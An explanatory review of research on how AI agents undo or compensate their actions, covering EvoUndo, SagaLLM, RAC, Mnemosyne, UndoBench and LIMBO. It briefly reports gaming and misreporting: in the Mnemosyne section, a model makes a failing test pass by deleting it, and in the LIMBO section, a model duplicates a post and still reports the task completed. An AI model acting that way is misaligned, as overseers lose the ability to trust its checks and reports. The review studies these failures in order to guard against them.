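The smaller language, L0, can save and restore settings, prompts, tools and the rules that route requests. The richer language, L1, adds operations for middleware, listeners, files and network connections, and can combine several kinds of restoration in a set order.

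For example, the difference matters when an agent puts a rate limiter, which caps the number of requests, at the front of the middleware chain. The order of the chain affects how the system behaves, so the undo has to restore every component to its old position. L0 has no operation for this, so a model restricted to L0 will fail however capable it is.

To find out how many of the failures had this cause, Sah and colleagues wrote a program that constructs undos without a language model. For each operation in the modification, it adds a step that saves the earlier value and a step that restores it, and it arranges the restoring steps in reverse order. The program found a working undo for 48 of the 197 failures with L0 and for 191 with L1. It failed on the other six because its simple rules mishandled some middleware positions and tool names, so those six may still be recoverable.

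Judging by this program's results, then, at least 143 of the 197 failures needed operations that L0 did not have. The result also raises doubts about whether these undos needed a language model. The program had information that the model lacked, including details of the test states, so the comparison is unfair to the model. But the program does little more than a saga does, and it solved more cases than the model did in any of the later experiments.

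The smaller language does not fully explain the results of the first attempts. The undo passed for 91 of the 100 listener modifications on the first attempt, even though L0 has no operations for listeners. Those attempts may not have been restricted to L0, but the paper does not specify whether they were.

### Better feedback or a richer language

Sah and colleagues then tested both possible improvements in a two-by-two experiment. The model got either coarse or detailed feedback and worked in either L0 or L1, again with up to four attempts.

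Coarse feedback consisted of the name of the affected part of the system, a statement that the undo was incomplete, and the undo's success rates. Detailed feedback, which the paper calls state-grounded, added the order of the modification's effects and the exact places where the recovered state differed from the original. The table shows how many failures the model repaired.

| Feedback and language | 48 failures that L0 could undo | 143 failures that needed L1 | All 197 |
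|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse, L0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detailed, L0 | 38 | 0 | 38 |
| Coarse, L1 | 38 | 142 | 180 |
| Detailed, L1 | 34 | 133 | 167 |

Where L0 was sufficient, detailed feedback raised the number of repairs from 0 to 38 of 48. The model could already express the right undo but did not produce it until the feedback showed where the state was wrong. Because the extra details were added together, the experiment cannot show which of them helped.

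On the 143 tasks where L0 was insufficient, detailed feedback made no difference, but switching to L1 raised the number of repairs from 0 to 142. When the model had detailed feedback but was restricted to L0, 48 percent of its answers to these tasks used an operation that only L1 allows, so it often seems to have identified roughly what it needed. The system rejected these answers and counted them as failed attempts.

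Repair with L1 and coarse feedback raised the share of useful modifications with an accepted undo from 59 percent to 96 percent (461 of 478), including those that succeeded on the first attempt.

Combining L1 with detailed feedback did slightly worse than L1 alone, with 133 repairs instead of 142 among the failures that needed it. The model failed at ten repairs it had made with coarse feedback and succeeded at one it had missed. In five of the ten, it broke the undo into unsuitable pieces. In three it got the order wrong, and in two it saved too much and overwrote things it should have left alone. Sah and colleagues describe these patterns without claiming that the feedback caused them.

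A second model, Qwen3.8-27B, did not show this drop. Sah and colleagues ran it on 96 of the failures, half from each group. Of the 48 tasks that needed L1, it repaired 18 with L1 and coarse feedback and 21 with L1 and detailed feedback, a difference small enough to be chance. Qwen also answered under stricter formatting rules than gpt-oss-120b, so the different result could be due to the model, the format or the smaller sample.

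Both improvements helped Qwen, as they had helped gpt-oss-120b. The right operations made a correct undo possible for both models, but only gpt-oss-120b could reliably write one. With L1 and coarse feedback, it repaired 47 of 48 tasks, while Qwen repaired 18 of the same 48.

### Results on new tasks

The near-perfect score with L1 did not carry over to new tasks. Sah and colleagues prepared 300 new tasks, 50 of each type, and had gpt-oss-120b write undos in L1 with coarse feedback. They tested every final undo from 100 hidden starting states. Across several versions of the experiment, 152 to 165 of the 300 undos met the standard, just over half.

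The gap is clearest for middleware. In the first experiment, L1 with coarse feedback repaired at least 71 of the 72 middleware failures that needed it. On the new tasks, in the version with the strictest checks, only six of 50 middleware undos met the standard, compared with all 50 undos for settings.

Two differences between the experiments could explain part of the gap. In the first, the feedback included the undo's overall scores on the hidden test states, so the model had some guidance from the test it was trying to pass. The new tasks withheld these scores. The first experiment also counted only modifications that had achieved their purpose. Sah and colleagues do not analyse the gap, but the lower figure probably better predicts how the method would do on unfamiliar modifications.

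The new tasks also show that stricter checking rejects some good undos along with the bad ones. When an undo had to work in only two visible starting states, the system accepted 179 undos, 30 of which failed the hidden test. When it had to work in 20, the system accepted 105, none of which failed, but it rejected 47 that would have passed.

### Generated undos against saved values

Sah and colleagues used the same 300 tasks to compare generated undos with writing back saved values. In each run, an agent made one change and then a second, legitimate one, and the undo had to remove the first while keeping the second.

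| Method | Second modification elsewhere | Second modification in the same part |
|---|---|---|
| Restore everything from a full copy | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Restore saved values for the affected parts only | 300 of 300 | 159 of 300 |
| Run the generated undo | 243 of 300 | 131 of 300 |

Restoring the full copy always failed because it erased the second modification. Restoring only the affected values beat the generated undo in both settings, and the generated undo never succeeded on a task where that method failed. Both methods did much worse when the two modifications touched the same part of the system, such as the same middleware chain.

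Sah and colleagues intend EvoUndo for state that cannot simply be saved and written back, such as an open network connection. Their comparison did not cover such cases, so it is still unknown whether a generated undo would do better there. Where the old values can be saved and restored, these results give no reason to have a model write the undo.

All of this evidence comes from an in-memory simulation of an agent's configuration. The experiments involved no outside services or programs beyond the system's control, and they did not test compensation for effects that cannot be reversed. They covered two language models and never let either rewrite the original modification to make it easier to undo, as the shop's agent could have done by keeping the 260 ids. The paper is also a preprint by four independent researchers. Its 41 percent failure rate is a useful warning about agents that reconfigure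 themselves, but it does not measure how often a model would correctly cancel an airline or hotel booking.

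## When the model chooses the compensating tool and its parameters

An agent that books travel rarely needs new code to undo a booking, because airlines and hotels already offer ways to cancel. The model only has to pick a tool and fill in its parameters. With only these tools, it cannot write a database command that empties the wrong table, but it can still pick the wrong tool or fill in the wrong values. To pick the tool, it has to match the original tool with the one that undoes it, such as book_flight with cancel_flight. To fill in the parameters, it needs a parameter mapping, a rule for which earlier inputs and outputs supply the values. For the flight, the mapping gives cancel_flight the booking reference that book_flight returned.

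SagaLLM and RAC can both let a model choose the compensating tool and its parameters. SagaLLM prepares its compensations before the agent acts, while RAC looks for them after a failure.

### How SagaLLM prepares compensations

In a classical saga, a programmer writes the compensations. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, have language models generate them. Their main example is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne on a budget of $5,000. A person plans and approves the itinerary, and SagaLLM then builds the workflow:

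1. It turns the approved plan into a network of tasks, such as booking the Berlin hotel, and links the tasks that depend on each other.
2. For each task and each link, it defines a log format, an agent that does the work and another agent that compensates for it.
3. It checks the network, the constraints and the compensations, and revises them until they pass.

The bookings start only after this, so a developer could inspect every compensation before the agent spends any money. But a compensation prepared before the booking has to take the booking reference from the log later. This is one reason the flight agent returns a confirmation number, the total cost and the cancellation policy with each booking.

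During execution, a separate validation agent checks the inputs of each booking and then its output. Chang and Geng's examples include checking that the output has all required fields, that the hotels cover every night, and that the total stays under $5,000. These checks can catch a bad plan, but none of the examples tests whether a compensation suits its booking or will use the right reference. Chang and Geng leave formal verification of the generated compensation code to future work.

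When a check fails, a coordinating agent uses the dependencies to identify the affected bookings and runs their compensations in reverse order. The validation agent then checks the resulting state, and SagaLLM replans that part of the trip. It involves a person only if it cannot find a plan that meets the constraints.

In an earlier version of the paper, Chang and Geng specify that a failure at step j triggers the compensations for steps j − 1 back to 1. Step j needs no compensation if a failed step leaves nothing behind, as with a database transaction. But when a step involves an outside company, such as a hotel, the company may already have confirmed a room when the validation agent rejects the booking, perhaps because the dates leave a gap. The rollback then has to cancel step j's reservation as well.

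In March 2025, Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM and four standalone language models on planning problems. In one problem, friends share cars to reach a wedding, and a traffic alert at 1 pm forces a new plan. DeepSeek R1's new schedule had a driver leave for the airport after the alert, although he had arrived there at 12:40. This error is a good reason to keep a log outside the model, because a model that loses track of what has happened cannot determine what to undo. However, the problems were about schedules, and the results do not measure how often a generated compensation would cancel the right booking.

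### How RAC rolls back from a log

Perera and colleagues designed RAC for agents that decide on their next step as they go, so it cannot prepare a complete set of compensations from a plan. It attaches to an existing agent and intercepts the agent's tool calls:

1. Before a tool runs, RAC logs its name and parameters and marks the call as pending.
2. If the call succeeds, RAC adds the result to the log and marks the call as completed.
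3. If the call fails, RAC waits and tries again, unless the error looks permanent. (A retry can book twice if the original request went through unnoticed.)
4. If retrying does not help, RAC asks a language model for an alternative tool and tries that.
5. If no alternative works, RAC rolls back the completed actions in reverse order.
6. RAC adds a summary of what happened to the agent's context, and the agent continues from there.

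When the car booking fails in the trip example, the model might suggest another rental company. If that company has no cars either, RAC cancels the hotel and then the flight. RAC always rolls back everything, even if the traveller would rather keep the flight and take a train. Perera and colleagues leave partial rollback to future work.

To cancel a booking, RAC needs a compensating tool and a parameter mapping. It first checks the settings supplied by the agent's developer, then the annotations on the tool, and finally prompts a language model. The paper's overview puts the annotations before the settings, so a builder would need to check the code to see which order it follows. If RAC finds the tool but no mapping, it prompts a model for the mapping and gives it the inputs and outputs of all previous tool calls.

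In the published pseudocode, if a compensation produces an error, RAC stops compensating and reports the error to the user. So if cancel_hotel fails, RAC leaves the flight booked too. That is sensible here, because cancelling the flight while the room is still booked could add $90 to the hotel bill. If the bookings were unrelated, the traveller would pay for a flight that RAC could have cancelled.

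### Why a log does not make the mapping correct

Perera and colleagues call RAC deterministic, and ordinary code does run its log and rollback. But if a model supplied the wrong pair or mapping, the code will execute that mistake just as reliably. The log can show that cancel_flight ran with a certain reference and returned no error, but not that the reference was correct.

Suppose the traveller books through a company account, and the agent listed the account's existing reservations at the start to avoid clashes. The log then contains four references:

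| Reference | Booking | Made by |
|---|---|---|
| FL-7Q2K | Flight for this trip, $420 | The agent |
| FL-3D9M | Flight next month | The traveller |
| HT-58301 | Room for this trip, $360 | The agent |
| HT-58344 | Room in the same hotel, same nights | A colleague |

The model sees all four when it chooses the parameters, and it could make any of these mistakes:

- **Wrong booking.** The model picks the right tool, cancel_flight, but passes it FL-3D9M. The airline cancels next month's flight and confirms the cancellation, and RAC marks the original booking as compensated. The traveller has lost a flight he wanted and still has the one he didn't want.
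- **Someone else's booking.** The model passes HT-58344 to cancel_hotel. The company account has permission to cancel both rooms, so the hotel accepts the request, and the colleague arrives to find no room.
- **Wrong amount.** The model cancels the right room but then has to return the money to the trip's budget, a step that SagaLLM's hotel compensation includes. It enters the $360 that the room cost, although the hotel keeps $40. The budget now shows $40 that the traveller doesn't have, and a later booking may exceed the real limit.

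None of these produces an error message. A simple rule in code would prevent the first two by letting a cancellation use only the reference that the logged booking call returned. It would not prevent the wrong amount, because the correct figure, $320, appears only in the hotel's terms or in its reply to the cancellation. RAC's pseudocode takes the parameters from the inputs and outputs of the call it is undoing, so a mapping for the budget would need another source.

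### How small errors add up

Suppose a model picks the right tool 98 percent of the time and, when it does, fills in the parameters correctly 95 percent of the time. These figures are only illustrative. The chance that a single compensation is correct is then:

0.98 × 0.95 ≈ 0.93

A rollback of three bookings is correct only if all three compensations are. If the errors are independent, the chance of that is:

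0.93 × 0.93 × 0.93 ≈ 0.81

About one rollback in five would contain a mistake. With ten bookings, it would be about half.

These odds would change if the errors were related. A model that misunderstands the format of an airline's references will probably misunderstand it for every flight. In the extreme case, the model gets either all three compensations right or none, and the chance of a correct rollback stays at 0.93. Rollbacks would then fail less often than if the errors were independent, but each failure would affect all three compensations.

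By the same figures, a developer who specifies the tool in advance raises the chance of a correct three-step rollback from 0.81 to about 0.86. Most of the remaining risk comes from the parameters, so specifying the mapping as well would help more.

### RAC's results

Perera and colleagues compared RAC with SagaLLM and two ordinary agents built in LangGraph, a framework for writing agents. One of the ordinary agents had extra instructions and examples on how to recover from failures. Unless otherwise stated, all four systems used Gemini 2.5 Flash, and RAC used the model to find both the compensating tools and the mappings. Each system attempted each problem three times, with a limit of one million tokens (the units of text that a model processes).

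On τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, RAC left an acceptable result in 97 percent of airline tasks, 100 percent of retail tasks and 99 percent of telecom tasks. SagaLLM scored 97, 98 and 100 percent. However, declining a task can also count as an acceptable result. In telecom, the only area where the benchmark itself counts completed tasks, RAC completed 99 percent and SagaLLM 2 percent. These scores are weak evidence about the quality of the undo steps, because they combine runs that needed a rollback with runs that did not.

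The planning problems come closer to the question. Perera and colleagues took five from REALM-Bench, a set of planning and scheduling tasks, and added three with failures that the instructions do not mention. For most of them, they also ran RAC with mappings written by hand:

| Problem | Solved, model's mappings | Solved, hand-written mappings | Compensations, model's mappings | Compensations, hand-written mappings |
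|---|---|---|---|---|
| P5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | – | – |
| P6 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | – | – |
| P8 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 8 | 6.33 |
| P9 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 | 6 |
| P11 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 | 3.33 |
| P12, temporary machine failures | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | – | – |
| P13, permanent machine failures | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 | 0.33 |
| P14, group booking | 2 of 3 | not reported | 15 | not reported |

The paper is inconsistent about P6, since a later comparison of models gives RAC only one success in three on that problem with Gemini.

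The model's mappings may not be as good as they look next to the hand-written ones, because RAC solved several of these problems without compensating for anything, so a bad mapping would have done no harm. Oddly, in P9 and P11 RAC ran no compensations with the model's mappings but averaged six and 3.33, respectively, with the hand-written ones. The agent may have taken a different route in those runs, or the model may have failed to find a compensating tool, in which case RAC would have assumed that there was nothing to undo. Perera and colleagues do not explain the difference, and the success scores don't show which explanation is right.

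### The group booking

P14 most resembles the trip example. The agent has to book separate flights for three people, one after another. The test makes the third booking fail, so the agent then has to cancel the first two.

RAC managed this in two of three runs and SagaLLM in one of three. Both ordinary agents failed every time. RAC recorded 15 compensations, although only two bookings needed cancelling. Other figures in the same column are fractions such as 6.33, so 15 is probably an average per run. RAC hands control back to the agent after a rollback, so the agent may have booked the flights again, failed again and triggered another rollback. Perera and colleagues do not say whether this happened. With a real airline, each extra round could add fees, and each extra compensation could cancel the wrong booking.

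Perera and colleagues then repeated six of the problems, including P14, with GPT-5.4, a stronger reasoning model. RAC solved the other five problems in every run, but RAC and the other three systems all failed P14 all three times. The researchers attribute the declines with GPT-5.4 to hallucinations but do not report whether the model invented a tool, a parameter or something else.

There were too few attempts to show that the stronger model is worse at rollbacks. RAC succeeded in two of six attempts at P14, and if the two models were equally good, both successes would come from the same model 40 percent of the time by chance. A perfect score is also weak evidence, because a system that solves a problem only half the time will solve it three times in a row in one case out of eight.

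P14 also has no reported run with hand-written mappings. Such a run would have been most informative on this problem, because it could have separated mapping errors from failures elsewhere in the agent. Without it, the results don't show whether the failures came from the tool the model chose, the parameters it set or its behaviour after the rollback.

The comparison with SagaLLM needs even more caution. Perera and colleagues could not get the published SagaLLM code to work, and its developers did not reply when contacted. They filled in a missing part from the paper's description, changed the prompts for a newer version of LangGraph and fixed errors in the code that SagaLLM generated. They published the modified version so others could check it, but its results may differ from those of Chang and Geng's own system. In one extra run of P13 without the usual limits, the modified version kept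 replanning and made about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before giving up. Most of RAC's developers work at WSO2, the software company that publishes the RAC code, and no outside group seems to have repeated the comparison.

### Parameter errors in ordinary tool calls

RAC's tests do not give an error rate for parameters, so the best available evidence comes from tool calls in general, though good figures are hard to find there too. *Getting the Parameters Right* (2026) notes that one widely used benchmark, BFCL, includes parameter correctness in a single score for the whole call, while another, τ-bench, reveals a wrong parameter only through the task's outcome.

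*Agent Seer* (2026) separately measures how well a system chooses tools and parameters when it generates test scenarios, including the required tool calls, from tool descriptions. The system chose the right tools in 77 percent of records but got all the parameters right in only 42 percent. When it got parameters wrong, it usually had the right names and types but the wrong values. Wrong values were the main fault in 223 records, compared with 31 for wrong types and 11 for wrong names. Because the system was writing scenarios rather than operating live tools, these percentages can't be used as an agent's failure rate.

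In other tests, models have more trouble choosing the right tool. In *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (2026), Grok-4 picked the wrong tool 24 percent of the time, and some smaller models trained specially for tool use did so more than 30 percent of the time. Invented parameters and wrong types were less common. Which kind of error is more common evidently depends on the model and the task, so the 98 and 95 percent in the calculation above could easily be reversed for a particular agent.

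A compensation usually needs a value that an earlier call returned, such as the booking reference FL-7Q2K. *Training LLMs for Multi-Step Tool Orchestration* (2026) found far fewer errors when models passed a value from one call to the next than when they had to extract a value from the user's request. Copying FL-7Q2K into cancel_flight may therefore be one of the easier tasks for a model. It becomes harder when the log contains several similar references or the right value is missing. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, cites a 2024 study in which models tended to invent a plausible value for a missing parameter instead of asking the user.

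Some errors are easy to detect. *AgentEscapeBench* (2026), which tests agents on unfamiliar tools, found that GPT-5 left out required parameters an average of 8.7 times per task at one of the difficulty levels. A service will normally reject an incomplete request, and the agent can try again, but a request with a valid reference to the wrong booking won't produce that kind of error.

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested what happens after this quieter kind of error. The experimenters secretly replaced one parameter in an agent's first tool call with a wrong value that the tool would still accept. The share of failed runs rose from 52.4 to 74.5 percent. Of the 516 runs that had succeeded without the change, 286 failed with it, and in 157 of these the agent never repeated the call with the correct value. The tests included some older models and did not involve undoing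 anything, but they suggest that a builder should not count on an agent to notice that it has cancelled the wrong flight.

### Checking the model's choice in code

If models make such mistakes and often miss them, one answer is to let the model propose a compensation and have ordinary code decide whether to run it. *Mnemosyne* (Chang and Geng, 2026), a later paper by SagaLLM's developers, treats everything a model generates, including repairs and compensations, as an untrusted proposal. A program checks each proposal against declared rules and the current state, and only accepted proposals take effect.

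One of these rules rejects any compensation that would leave in place an action that depends on the one being reversed. For example, if the developer has declared that the hotel's price depends on the flight, the program won't cancel the flight while the room is still booked. Another rule stops a repair from deleting the evidence of the problem it was meant to fix, as when a model makes a failing test "pass" by deleting the test.

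Chang and Geng ran four cases on Temporal, a system for managing long-running tasks, first with conventional checks and then with their own added. The conventional checks let through all three bad proposals, including a compensation that left a dependent action in place. The added checks stopped all three and still accepted the valid repair. Chang and Geng designed the cases to contain exactly the faults their checks cover, so the result shows that the checks work as intended, but not that they catch most real errors.

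In another test, Chang and Geng interrupted ten scheduling tasks and asked four models, from the Claude, GPT and DeepSeek families, how to continue. The program accepted 24 of the 40 proposals and rejected 16. They conclude that the models are not reliable planners of repairs. But only four of the 16 were explicit safety rejections, and one rejected repair changed two operations where the limit was one. The 40 percent rejection rate therefore depends on how strict the rules were and doesn't measure how often the compensations were wrong.

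The rules also protect only against the errors they cover. A rule that every cancellation must use the reference from the logged booking would prevent the traveller's other flight from being cancelled. But without a rule about cancellation fees, the program will accept a budget entry of $360.

### Declaring the compensation with the tool

A company that offers a booking tool knows how to cancel a booking, so it is in a better position than the model to specify the compensation. Perera and colleagues propose an extra annotation for tools that use the Model Context Protocol. The entry for book_flight would include this line:

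```json
"x-compensation-tool": "cancel_flight"
```

The tool's developer writes the annotation once, and any agent that understands it can use it. RAC added this annotation, which is not one of the protocol's four standard hints, so other software will probably ignore it.

The annotation contains only the name of a tool, which must be on the same server, so it cannot specify that a booking made through the airline's server needs a refund through a payment company's server. It also leaves out the mapping, the fee and the deadline. RAC still has to get the parameters from a model unless the agent's developer has supplied them separately, so the annotation alone would not prevent any of the three mistakes with the traveller's bookings.

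The curated entries that Kang and colleagues use in POLAR contain more information, and a person can inspect the resulting undo sequence before approving the action. But a general entry for cancel_hotel cannot include the fee for a particular room.

An agent permitted to make a booking should not automatically be permitted to cancel any booking on the account. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that controls what agents may do, does not compensate automatically and would require separate authorisation for any compensation. If that authorisation covered only HT-58301, a model that picked the wrong reference could not cancel the colleague's room.

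### Undo contexts

The service could also send the details of the undo with each result, which is the purpose of the "undo context" that *NaSh* proposes. *NaSh* does not fix a format, but the reply to book_hotel might look like this:

```json
{
  "reference": "HT-58301",
  "price": 360,
  "undo_context": {
    "tool": "cancel_hotel",
    "parameters": { "reference": "HT-58301" },
    "deadline": "2026-11-12T18:00:00Z",
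    "refund": 320
  }
}
```

RAC could store this in its log and later run the cancellation exactly as written, so no model would have to choose the tool, search the log for a reference or guess the refund. Gray's compensation log worked in much the same way, but the undo context adds the terms. These matter because a service may let a customer undo only part of a transaction. *NaSh* gives the example of a cloud service that can reverse an action but not the payment for it.

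*NaSh* suggests that a service that relies on others pass on only the earliest deadline. This is safe but can be too cautious. Suppose a travel agency's service books a flight and a hotel. If the flight's full refund ends at midnight and the hotel accepts cancellations for another month, an agent given only the midnight deadline might not try to cancel the room after midnight, even though it still could. Keeping a separate deadline for each booking would avoid this.

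*NaSh* proposes undo contexts but does not test them. They depend on services keeping the terms accurate, and a company may have little reason to make cancelling easier. They also cannot determine the order of a rollback by themselves. The airline has no record of the hotel booking, so its undo context could not include the extra $90 for the room. The hotel would have to include that condition in its own undo context, and the rollback program would have to read both before cancelling either booking.

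## When the outcome of an action, or of its undo, is unknown

Even if an undo context gives an agent everything it needs to cancel a booking, the agent may not find out whether the cancellation went through. Tool calls cross a network, which can lose a request or its reply. Engineers call it a lost acknowledgement when the remote action succeeds but the reply never reaches the agent. This can happen with both an action and its undo step.

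### A refund that times out

Suppose a hotel uses an agent to pay back guests who cancel. The traveller has cancelled the $360 room, and the hotel's agent asks a payment service to transfer $320 to him. After 30 seconds without a reply, the call times out. The agent cannot tell which of three things happened:

| What happened to the request | Transfers the agent can see | Total paid if it sends another | Total paid if it stops |
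|---|---|---|---|
| It never reached the service | None | $320 | $0 |
| The service made the transfer, but the reply got lost | One | $640 | $320 |
| The service is still processing it | None | $640 | $320 |

Querying the list of transfers will reveal the second case if the list is up to date. But an empty list is consistent with both the first and third cases, which require different responses.

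*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that checking alone cannot solve this. Any agent that relies only on what it observes, and always gets the refund paid within ten minutes when the original request never arrived, must send a second request within those ten minutes. If the original request did arrive but takes 15 minutes to process, the agent observes the same thing until then as it would if the request had been lost. It therefore sends the second request in this case too, and the guest receives $640. A more capable model would have the same problem, because the information it needs does not exist yet.

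An agent can resolve the uncertainty if the service has a commit bound, a guaranteed limit on how long an accepted request can take to have its effect. If the service guarantees five minutes and its list of transfers lags by at most two minutes, the agent can query the list seven minutes after sending the request. If the list is empty then, no transfer is coming. Li notes that few services document such a bound.

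The other solution is an idempotency key, an identifier that the agent sends with the request. A service that supports keys performs the request only once per key and returns the original result for any repeat. The hotel's agent could attach the key "refund-HT-58301" and keep sending the same request until it gets a reply. In all three cases, the guest would receive $320 once.

Retrying with an idempotency key works only if the first request carried the key and every retry uses the same one. The service also has to support keys, and some services ignore them without reporting an error. Keys can also expire, and after that a retry is as risky as one without a key.

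Some actions need no key because they are idempotent, meaning that repeating them changes nothing further. Cancelling room HT-58301 twice leaves it cancelled, and the billing service in Li's tests rejects a second refund of the same charge. Many undo steps are idempotent because they specify the one thing they reverse. Bank transfers and account credits usually are not, and neither is Gray's method of reversing the flight by subtracting $420 from the card balance, because running it twice subtracts $840.

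### Choosing the next step

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, describe the options an agent has after a timeout. It can query, wait, retry under a valid key, compensate, hand the task to a person, or continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. For the hotel's refund, a sensible order would be:

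1. If the original request carried a key that is still valid, send it again with the same key. The agent doesn't need to query or wait first.
2. Otherwise, query the service. If the transfer is there, the refund is done.
3. If it isn't there and the service guarantees a commit bound, wait until the bound and any lag in the list have passed, then query again. If there is still no transfer, send a new one.
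4. If the guest turns out to have received the money twice, compensate, for example by asking for the extra $320 back.
5. If none of this settles the matter, hand it to a person without sending anything more.

An agent can't tell from a timeout how long a service's idempotency keys last, how far its lists lag behind recent changes, whether it guarantees a commit bound, or whether a reply means that it has finished the work or only received the request. The builder has to learn these details for each service in advance.

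Compensation comes late in the order because it doesn't erase the duplicate. Li counts a double charge as a failure even if the agent later refunds it. Compensating before the outcome is known can also fail without anyone noticing. Suppose book_hotel times out and the agent immediately tries to cancel. The hotel replies that there is nothing to cancel. The delayed booking request then goes through, and the traveller has a booking that the agent has no record of.

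RAC may have a similar gap, since it rolls back the actions that its log marks as completed. A booking whose confirmation was lost would not be marked as completed, so under the published procedure RAC would leave it in place.

### UndoBench

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), by the same four researchers who built EvoUndo, measures how well agents recover from such faults. Each test runs the same task twice with the same random seed, once normally and once with a single injected fault. The normal run helps distinguish models that recover badly from models that cannot do the task at all.

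In the main study, the fault was always a lost acknowledgement, in which the change went through but the agent got an error. The study used 12 tasks, including a subscription renewal, a wire transfer and a call to an on-call engineer. Combining these tasks with two small open models (Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B), two agent frameworks, three recovery methods and 20 seeds gave 2,880 pairs.

| Metric | What it measures | Result |
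|---|---|---|
| Control success | Share of pairs whose normal run succeeded | 83.54% (2,406 of 2,880) |
| Recovery success rate (RSR) | Share of all pairs whose faulted run succeeded | 39.03% (1,124 of 2,880) |
| Conditional recovery success rate (CRSR) | The same, but only among pairs whose normal run succeeded | 46.72% (1,124 of 2,406) |
| Exactly-once rate (EOR) | Share of those same pairs whose faulted run reached the goal with no duplicate or missing effects | 46.72% |
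| Duplicate effect rate (DER) | Share of all pairs whose faulted run made some change more than once | 53.33% with naive retry (512 of 960) |
| Unsafe retry rate (URR) | Share of all pairs in which a retry caused a duplicate | 53.33% with naive retry |
| Missing effect rate (MER) | Share of all pairs whose faulted run ended without a required effect | 18 to 32% in a later test with commercial models |

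The agents could do most of the tasks, but they recovered from a lost acknowledgement less than half the time. Two of the seven metrics repeat others. CRSR equals EOR because a run with a duplicate never counted as a success, and URR equals DER because every duplicate came from a retry.

Naive retry means repeating a failed call up to three times. From the description, ordinary software seems to do this automatically, so the 53.33 percent probably reflects the retry rule more than the models' decisions. The test is also the worst case for retrying, because the change had always gone through already. In a later test with commercial models, the fault occurred before any change was made. Naive retry then recovered 78.44 percent of the runs that normally succeed, compared with 21.48 percent after a lost acknowledgement.

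### Why the keys helped so little

The second recovery method, which attached an idempotency key to every change, raised recovery from 42.77 percent to 53.49 percent. That is a modest gain for a method that should suit this fault exactly.

This is because only three of the 12 tasks used a service that checked the keys. With keys, recovery rose from 40 to 100 percent for the subscription renewal and from 65 to 100 percent for the wire transfer. The third task, which sends notifications to other programs, already recovered every time without them. In three other tasks, repeating the call did no lasting harm for other reasons. Git, for example, refuses to create the same tag twice. The services in the remaining six tasks ignored the keys, and in five of those tasks the retry caused a duplicate in all 400 trials.

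By the published counts, the keys led to 86 more recoveries than naive retry, 76 of them in the two payment tasks. With so few tasks, Sah and colleagues could not rule out that the overall gain was due to chance.

They then added key support to every service and ran the tasks with two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2. Recovery reached 97.24 percent (741 of 762), with no duplicates. Of the 21 failures, 17 happened before the model called any tool, and four at a later step, after the service had blocked the duplicate.

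With the original services, the commercial models had done no better than the small ones:

| Models | Normal success | Recovery, naive retry | Duplicates, naive retry | Recovery, keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Llama models | 83.54% | 42.77% | 53.33% | 53.49% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.04% | 21.08% | 65.62% | 33.33% |
| GLM-5.2 | 77.08% | 21.89% | 51.25% | 33.07% |

Sah and colleagues do not explain why recovery was lower. If the retries were automatic, a better model could have done little to prevent the duplicates.

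A method they added afterwards queries the service before retrying. It recovered every capable run in the 11 tasks where the normal run succeeded at least once. But in seven of those tasks, the method could not query the outcome, so it did nothing more. That counted as a recovery because the change had always gone through. If the request had been lost before reaching the service, doing nothing would have left the guest without a refund.

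UndoBench does not measure undo steps. It defines five points at which a fault can occur, one of them during compensation, but the experiments cover only three: before a change, midway through it, and after it but before the reply. Sah and colleagues say they did not study faults during compensation. None of the recovery methods they compared had a compensating action to run, and they left out a saga method for that reason.

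### What models do when the choice is theirs

In Li's benchmark, LIMBO, the model itself decides after a fault whether to query, wait, retry or call a human operator. Li ran nine recent models in 25,930 episodes on six simulated services, and a hidden ledger recorded every effect. The table shows how often the models duplicated a change. It omits GPT-4.1, which completed only part of the tests.

| Fault | Six stronger models | Two weaker models |
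|---|---|---|
| The change went through, but the reply got lost | 0.5% | 18% |
| The change went through, but the service reported an error | 8% | 47% |
| The request was still in flight when the call timed out | 56% | about 70% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% | 75% |

The 0.5 percent and UndoBench's 53.33 percent concern the same fault, but LIMBO's stronger models nearly always queried the service before trying again, while naive retry repeats the call without checking. Li also tested automatic retries by software between the model and the service. These lowered the share of episodes in which every action happened exactly once from 72 to 50 percent, because the duplicate already existed before the model saw anything. A builder should therefore switch off automatic retries for any change that has no key.

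Querying did not help when the request was still being processed. In one episode, Claude Opus 5.5 published an announcement on LinkedIn and got a timeout. It listed the recent posts, didn't find the announcement and published it again. The first post then appeared, 90 seconds after the original request, and the model reported the task as completed. In the same situation, GPT-6 Astra escalated instead of publishing again, and the announcement appeared once.

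The models' waiting did not help either. All 123 episodes in which the model waited at least a minute before trying again ended with a duplicate. Almost all of these models had based their wait on the list's documented lag, which is unrelated to how long a request can stay in flight.

Being able to query the outcome of a change sometimes led to more duplicates. The stronger models duplicated around 30 percent of the changes without keys that they could check, compared with 13 percent of changes they had no way to check. They usually called the operator, who knew the true outcome, if they could not check, but if they could, they trusted an empty list as evidence that the change had not been made.

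Li also compared waiting before checking with using keys, and had software enforce the wait. When every delayed request took exactly 90 seconds, a two-minute wait brought exactly-once success to 99 percent. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, an hour's wait brought it to only 84 percent, and the average episode took 50 simulated minutes. With keys available on every change, the models reached 92 percent in under a minute. Li chose this spread of delays, so the percentages would differ for a real service, but no fixed wait can cover delays that have no upper limit.

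When keys were available, the remaining failures came from how the models used them. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. Of the 56 retries whose first request had no key, 68 percent caused one. In two other retries, the model made up a new key, once by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both caused duplicates. Software that assigns one key to each intended action and never lets the model change it would prevent both mistakes.

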